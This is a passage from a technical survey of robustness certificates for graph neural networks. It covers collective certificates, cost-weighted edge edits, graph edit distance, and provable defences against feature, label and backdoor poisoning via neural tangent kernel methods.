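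That check will often fail when the attacker can add edges. With local budgets, the most damaging new edge leads to the same node from every node that can add it. In an undirected graph, that shared endpoint would gain a link from each of them and soon exceed its own budget. The low certified shares for edge additions, such as 13% on Cora-ML, may therefore understate how many nodes would withstand an attack on an undirected graph.

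Policy iteration cannot simply require both directions of an edge to change together, because it relies on choosing the edges at each node separately. The bilinear program does enforce this, because its permitted set contains only symmetric matrices.

### One attack for the whole graph

Günnemann distinguishes local attacks, which aim at one node, from global attacks, which try to change many predictions with a single altered graph. Per-node certificates cover local attacks. Using the number of certified nodes to measure robustness to global attacks assumes that the attacker can use a different graph for each target. Some of those graphs may be incompatible, and their combined changes may far exceed the budget.

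*Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) gave the first certificate for a shared attack. It combines per-node certificates from any existing method, using the fact that in a network with two rounds of message passing, each target's prediction depends only on the graph within two steps of it. Deleting an edge further away has no effect on that prediction.

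For edge deletions, let $p_n$ be the smallest number of deletions against which node $n$'s own certificate fails, and let $R_n$ be the edges that can influence its prediction. The variable $b_e$ is 1 if the attacker deletes edge $e$, and $t_n$ is 1 if node $n$ loses its guarantee. The attacker's best result is

$$\max \sum_n t_n \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{e\in R_n} b_e \ge p_n t_n \ \text{ for every } n,\qquad \sum_e b_e\le B.$$

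All the other nodes keep their predictions, whichever graph the attacker chooses. The certificate guarantees how many such nodes there are, but not which ones. Solving the program with 0–1 variables takes too long on large graphs, so Schuchardt and colleagues let the variables take any value between 0 and 1. This can only help the attacker, so the guarantee remains valid.

Suppose five nodes have separate neighbourhoods, and each node's certificate covers one edge deletion but not two. If an attacker can make four deletions in total, the per-node certificates guarantee none of the five predictions. The collective certificate guarantees three, because the attacker needs at least two deletions to change each one. If the neighbourhoods overlapped, two deletions in the shared part could affect several nodes at once, and the guarantee would be weaker.

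In the best-known result, which concerns node features, the average certifiable radius for deleted feature entries rose from 7.18 to 351.73 for a smoothed GCN on Citeseer. The average runs over budgets for the whole graph, weighted by the share of nodes certified at each budget, so it does not mean that a typical node's prediction stays the same under 352 changes near it. Across the graph's 2,110 nodes, 352 changes is about one for every six nodes. With Zügner and Günnemann's feature certificate in place of smoothing, the figure for added entries rose from 17.12 to 971.36.

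The gain was also large when the attacker could delete both features and edges. On Cora-ML, per-node counting could guarantee half the nodes against at most 6 feature deletions, while the collective certificate could guarantee half against up to 39. These certificates took 107 seconds each on average. Certificates for feature deletions only took 2 seconds on Cora-ML, 0.3 on Citeseer and 336 on PubMed.

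The program can also include limits that randomised smoothing does not support, such as a local budget or a cap on the number of nodes the attacker controls. On Cora-ML, the certified share at a total of 1,000 deletions more than doubled when the attacker was restricted to one deletion per node.

An attacker who can add an edge between any two nodes can bring any part of the graph within two steps of the target, so $R_n$ has to include the whole graph. The collective certificate then gives the same result as counting nodes one by one, so Schuchardt and colleagues exclude edge additions.

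For π-PPNP, the method offers little even against deletions, because the random walker can travel any number of steps, whereas the APPNP networks in their experiments used information from only two steps away. But with local budgets, the PageRank certificate itself gives some information about shared attacks, because one graph is the worst for every target with the same predicted class and rival. Attacks therefore conflict only if they involve different pairs of classes.

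Cora-ML has 42 ordered pairs of classes, and every vulnerable node loses its predicted class on at least one of the 42 worst-case graphs. At least one of these graphs must therefore change at least 1/42 of the vulnerable predictions. With two classes, the share is at least half. Running the classifier on all 42 graphs shows how many predictions each one changes. The largest count is a lower limit on the damage a shared attack can do, and the number of vulnerable nodes is an upper limit. These limits can be far apart, as Tao and colleagues' attack on Cora-ML suggests. This method does not work under a global budget.

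### Edits that cost different amounts

Adding a link is often easier than deleting one. A fraudster can connect a new account to a respectable one, but may be unable to remove a link between two other people's accounts. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* extends the existing graph certificates to attacks where each addition has cost $c^+$ and each deletion has cost $c^-$. The budgets then limit the total cost of the edits instead of their number.

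In policy iteration, only the selection step changes. At each node, the algorithm solves a knapsack problem to find the set of flips with the highest total score within the budget, instead of taking the highest-scoring flips.

Choosing edge changes by score per unit of cost can miss the best set. Suppose a node has a budget of 4, an addition costs 3 and scores 5, and two possible deletions each cost 2 and score 3. The addition has the best ratio, but it leaves only one unit of budget, which is too little for a deletion. The two deletions together fit the budget and score 6. When all additions have one cost and all deletions have another, the exact solution is still easy to find. For any given number of additions and deletions, the best choice is the highest-scoring ones of each kind, so the algorithm only needs to compare the pairs of numbers that fit the budget.

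The same proof shows that the final graph is the worst one. It requires only that no permitted set of flips at a node has a higher total score than the selected set, and the knapsack solution guarantees this.

In the four-node graph with $h=(0.7,\,2,\,-1,\,-3)$, an attacker with a budget of two and equal edit costs could delete 1→2 and add 1→4, lowering node 1's margin to −0.2. If an addition costs two and a deletion costs one, making both edits costs three, which exceeds the budget. The worst attack within budget is then the deletion alone, which leaves a margin of 0.133, so the node is robust.

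With a global budget, each counter in the PageRank program is multiplied by the cost of its edit. Writing $c_{ij}$ for that cost, the relaxed constraint becomes

$$\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal F} c_{ij}\,\frac{d_i}{U_i}\,u^{\text{ch}}_{ij}\;\le\;B.$$

The bilinear method allows only deletions, so all its edits have the same cost, and doubling that cost is the same as halving the budgets. If each deletion costs two, budgets of $(5,10)$ allow at most two deletions at any one node and five in total.

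Raising the cost of an edit never makes certification harder, because it gives the attacker no new options. For π-PPNP on Cora-ML and Citeseer, raising the cost of additions from 1 to 4 almost tripled the share of correct and certified nodes in some cases. Raising the cost of deletions by the same factor added at most 2.9 percentage points on Citeseer. The policy-iteration certificate is exact for directed edits, so this difference reflects the classifier's real weakness to additions.

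Smoothing produced a similar pattern for GCNs, but that evidence is weaker because the noise deleted edges with probability 0.8 and added them with probability 0.001, which makes deletions much easier to certify than additions. Whole-graph classification did not always follow the pattern. On PROTEINS, certified accuracy at one budget was 61.2% when a deletion used four times as much of the budget as an addition, compared with 55.6% when additions used more.

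### Which changed graphs should keep their labels

*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* also questions what the number of edits measures. Suppose three nodes form the path 1–2–3. Two edits, deleting 1–2 and adding 1–3, give the path 1–3–2. If the nodes have no features, this is the same graph with the names of nodes 2 and 3 swapped. The correct labels should move with the names, so node 3 should now get the label that node 2 had, and a classifier that kept every label in place would be wrong.

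The paper therefore uses the graph edit distance, which measures how far apart two graphs are after one is renumbered to match the other as closely as possible. A prediction counts as robust if it stays the same after a few real edits, once any renumbering has been undone.

Deciding whether the graph edit distance is below a given limit is NP-hard, but a certificate doesn't have to compute it. Renumbering the nodes in a graph neural network's input normally just renumbers its output. When this holds, a network with an ordinary certificate for $B$ edits also gives the right renumbered answer on every renumbered version of the graphs covered. Existing proofs therefore cover many more graphs than their budgets suggest. Smoothing preserves this renumbering property because its noise doesn't depend on how the nodes are numbered. Voting methods that assign edges to groups by node identifier can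 lose it because renumbering changes the groups.

The argument applies only narrowly to citation networks, because renumbering moves a node's features along with its links. If an attacker swaps the links of two papers but leaves their words in place, the result is usually a different graph. The argument also doesn't determine how many real edits a graph can undergo before its correct labels change. Users can express a view on that through the costs they choose.

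### When the attacker edits the training data

The PageRank and bilinear certificates assume fixed weights, but poisoning changes the weights. Günnemann describes a poisoning attack as two nested problems, in which the attacker chooses the training data and training then finds the best weights for that data. A certificate against poisoning has to cover the result of training on every dataset the attacker is allowed to choose.

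Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, replaced the training problem with one whose solutions are easier to describe. If a network is extremely wide and trained with a particular loss, the soft-margin loss, it makes the same predictions as a support vector machine. This classifier predicts the class of node $t$ from the sign of

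$$p_t=\sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i\,\lambda_i\,Q_{ti},\qquad 0\le\lambda_i\le C,$$

where $y_i=\pm1$ are the $m$ training labels, $\lambda_i$ are weights found by training and $C$ is a constant. $Q$ is the network's neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly training on one node affects the output at another.

Training a support vector machine is a convex problem, and a list of equations and inequalities describes its solutions exactly. Adding these conditions as constraints turns the two nested problems into one. If the prediction keeps its sign at the worst point that satisfies the constraints, no permitted poisoning can change that sign.

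Gosch and colleagues assume that the attacker alters node features by a limited amount, at a limited number of nodes, while the edges stay fixed. Changing the features changes the kernel, so they compute a lower and an upper limit for each entry of $Q$ and let the entries vary between them. Some of the resulting kernels may not correspond to any real features, so the certificate is a lower bound. It also covers backdoor attacks, in which the attacker changes features of both the training data and the test node. They derived the kernel for APPNP, so the method applies to PageRank-based networks as well as to GCNs.

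Poisoned labels are easier to handle because they leave the kernel unchanged. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) therefore needs no bounds on the kernel's entries. Each unknown label is either 1 or −1, so linear inequalities can exactly describe the products of the labels and the training weights. This leads to a mixed-integer linear program that gives an exact certificate for infinitely wide networks and works for any kernel, including APPNP's.

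Sabanayagam and colleagues also derived a collective certificate, which assumes that a single set of poisoned labels must cause all the errors, because a defender usually trains a model only once. On the karate club network, one wrong label was enough to cut a GCN's accuracy by 50%, while a version without the ReLU was much more robust. For most networks, additional wrong labels did little to lower the worst-case accuracy over a middle range of budgets.

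Both methods work best with few training labels, because the size of the program depends on the number of labels. Their main weakness is that they assume a wide network. With high probability, a network whose narrowest layer has $w$ units differs from the support vector machine by at most a constant times $\ln w/\sqrt{w}$. This expression is 0.52 for 64 units, the width of the π-PPNP network in the 2019 experiments, and still 0.09 for 10,000 units. The π-PPNP network was also trained with a different loss, so neither certificate covers it.

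Other certificates do cover poisoned edges. Gosch and colleagues list a 2024 smoothing method by Lai and colleagues that protects against injected nodes with malicious links, but not against deletions. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) and *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) also cover changed edges. Extending the kernel method to edges would be harder than extending it to labels, because a changed edge can alter many entries of the kernel.

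For some PageRank classifiers, the 2019 certificate also covers edges edited before training. Label propagation has no trained weights, so it doesn't matter whether the attacker edits the edges before or after training. The same is true of π-PPNP if its scoring network learns from node features alone and the graph is used only at prediction, a change that reduced PPNP's accuracy only slightly on most of its test graphs. The defender must also choose α and decide when to stop training without using the edges. If the clean graph is within the budgets of the observed one, a positive worst-case margin then proves that the poisoned edges did not change the prediction.
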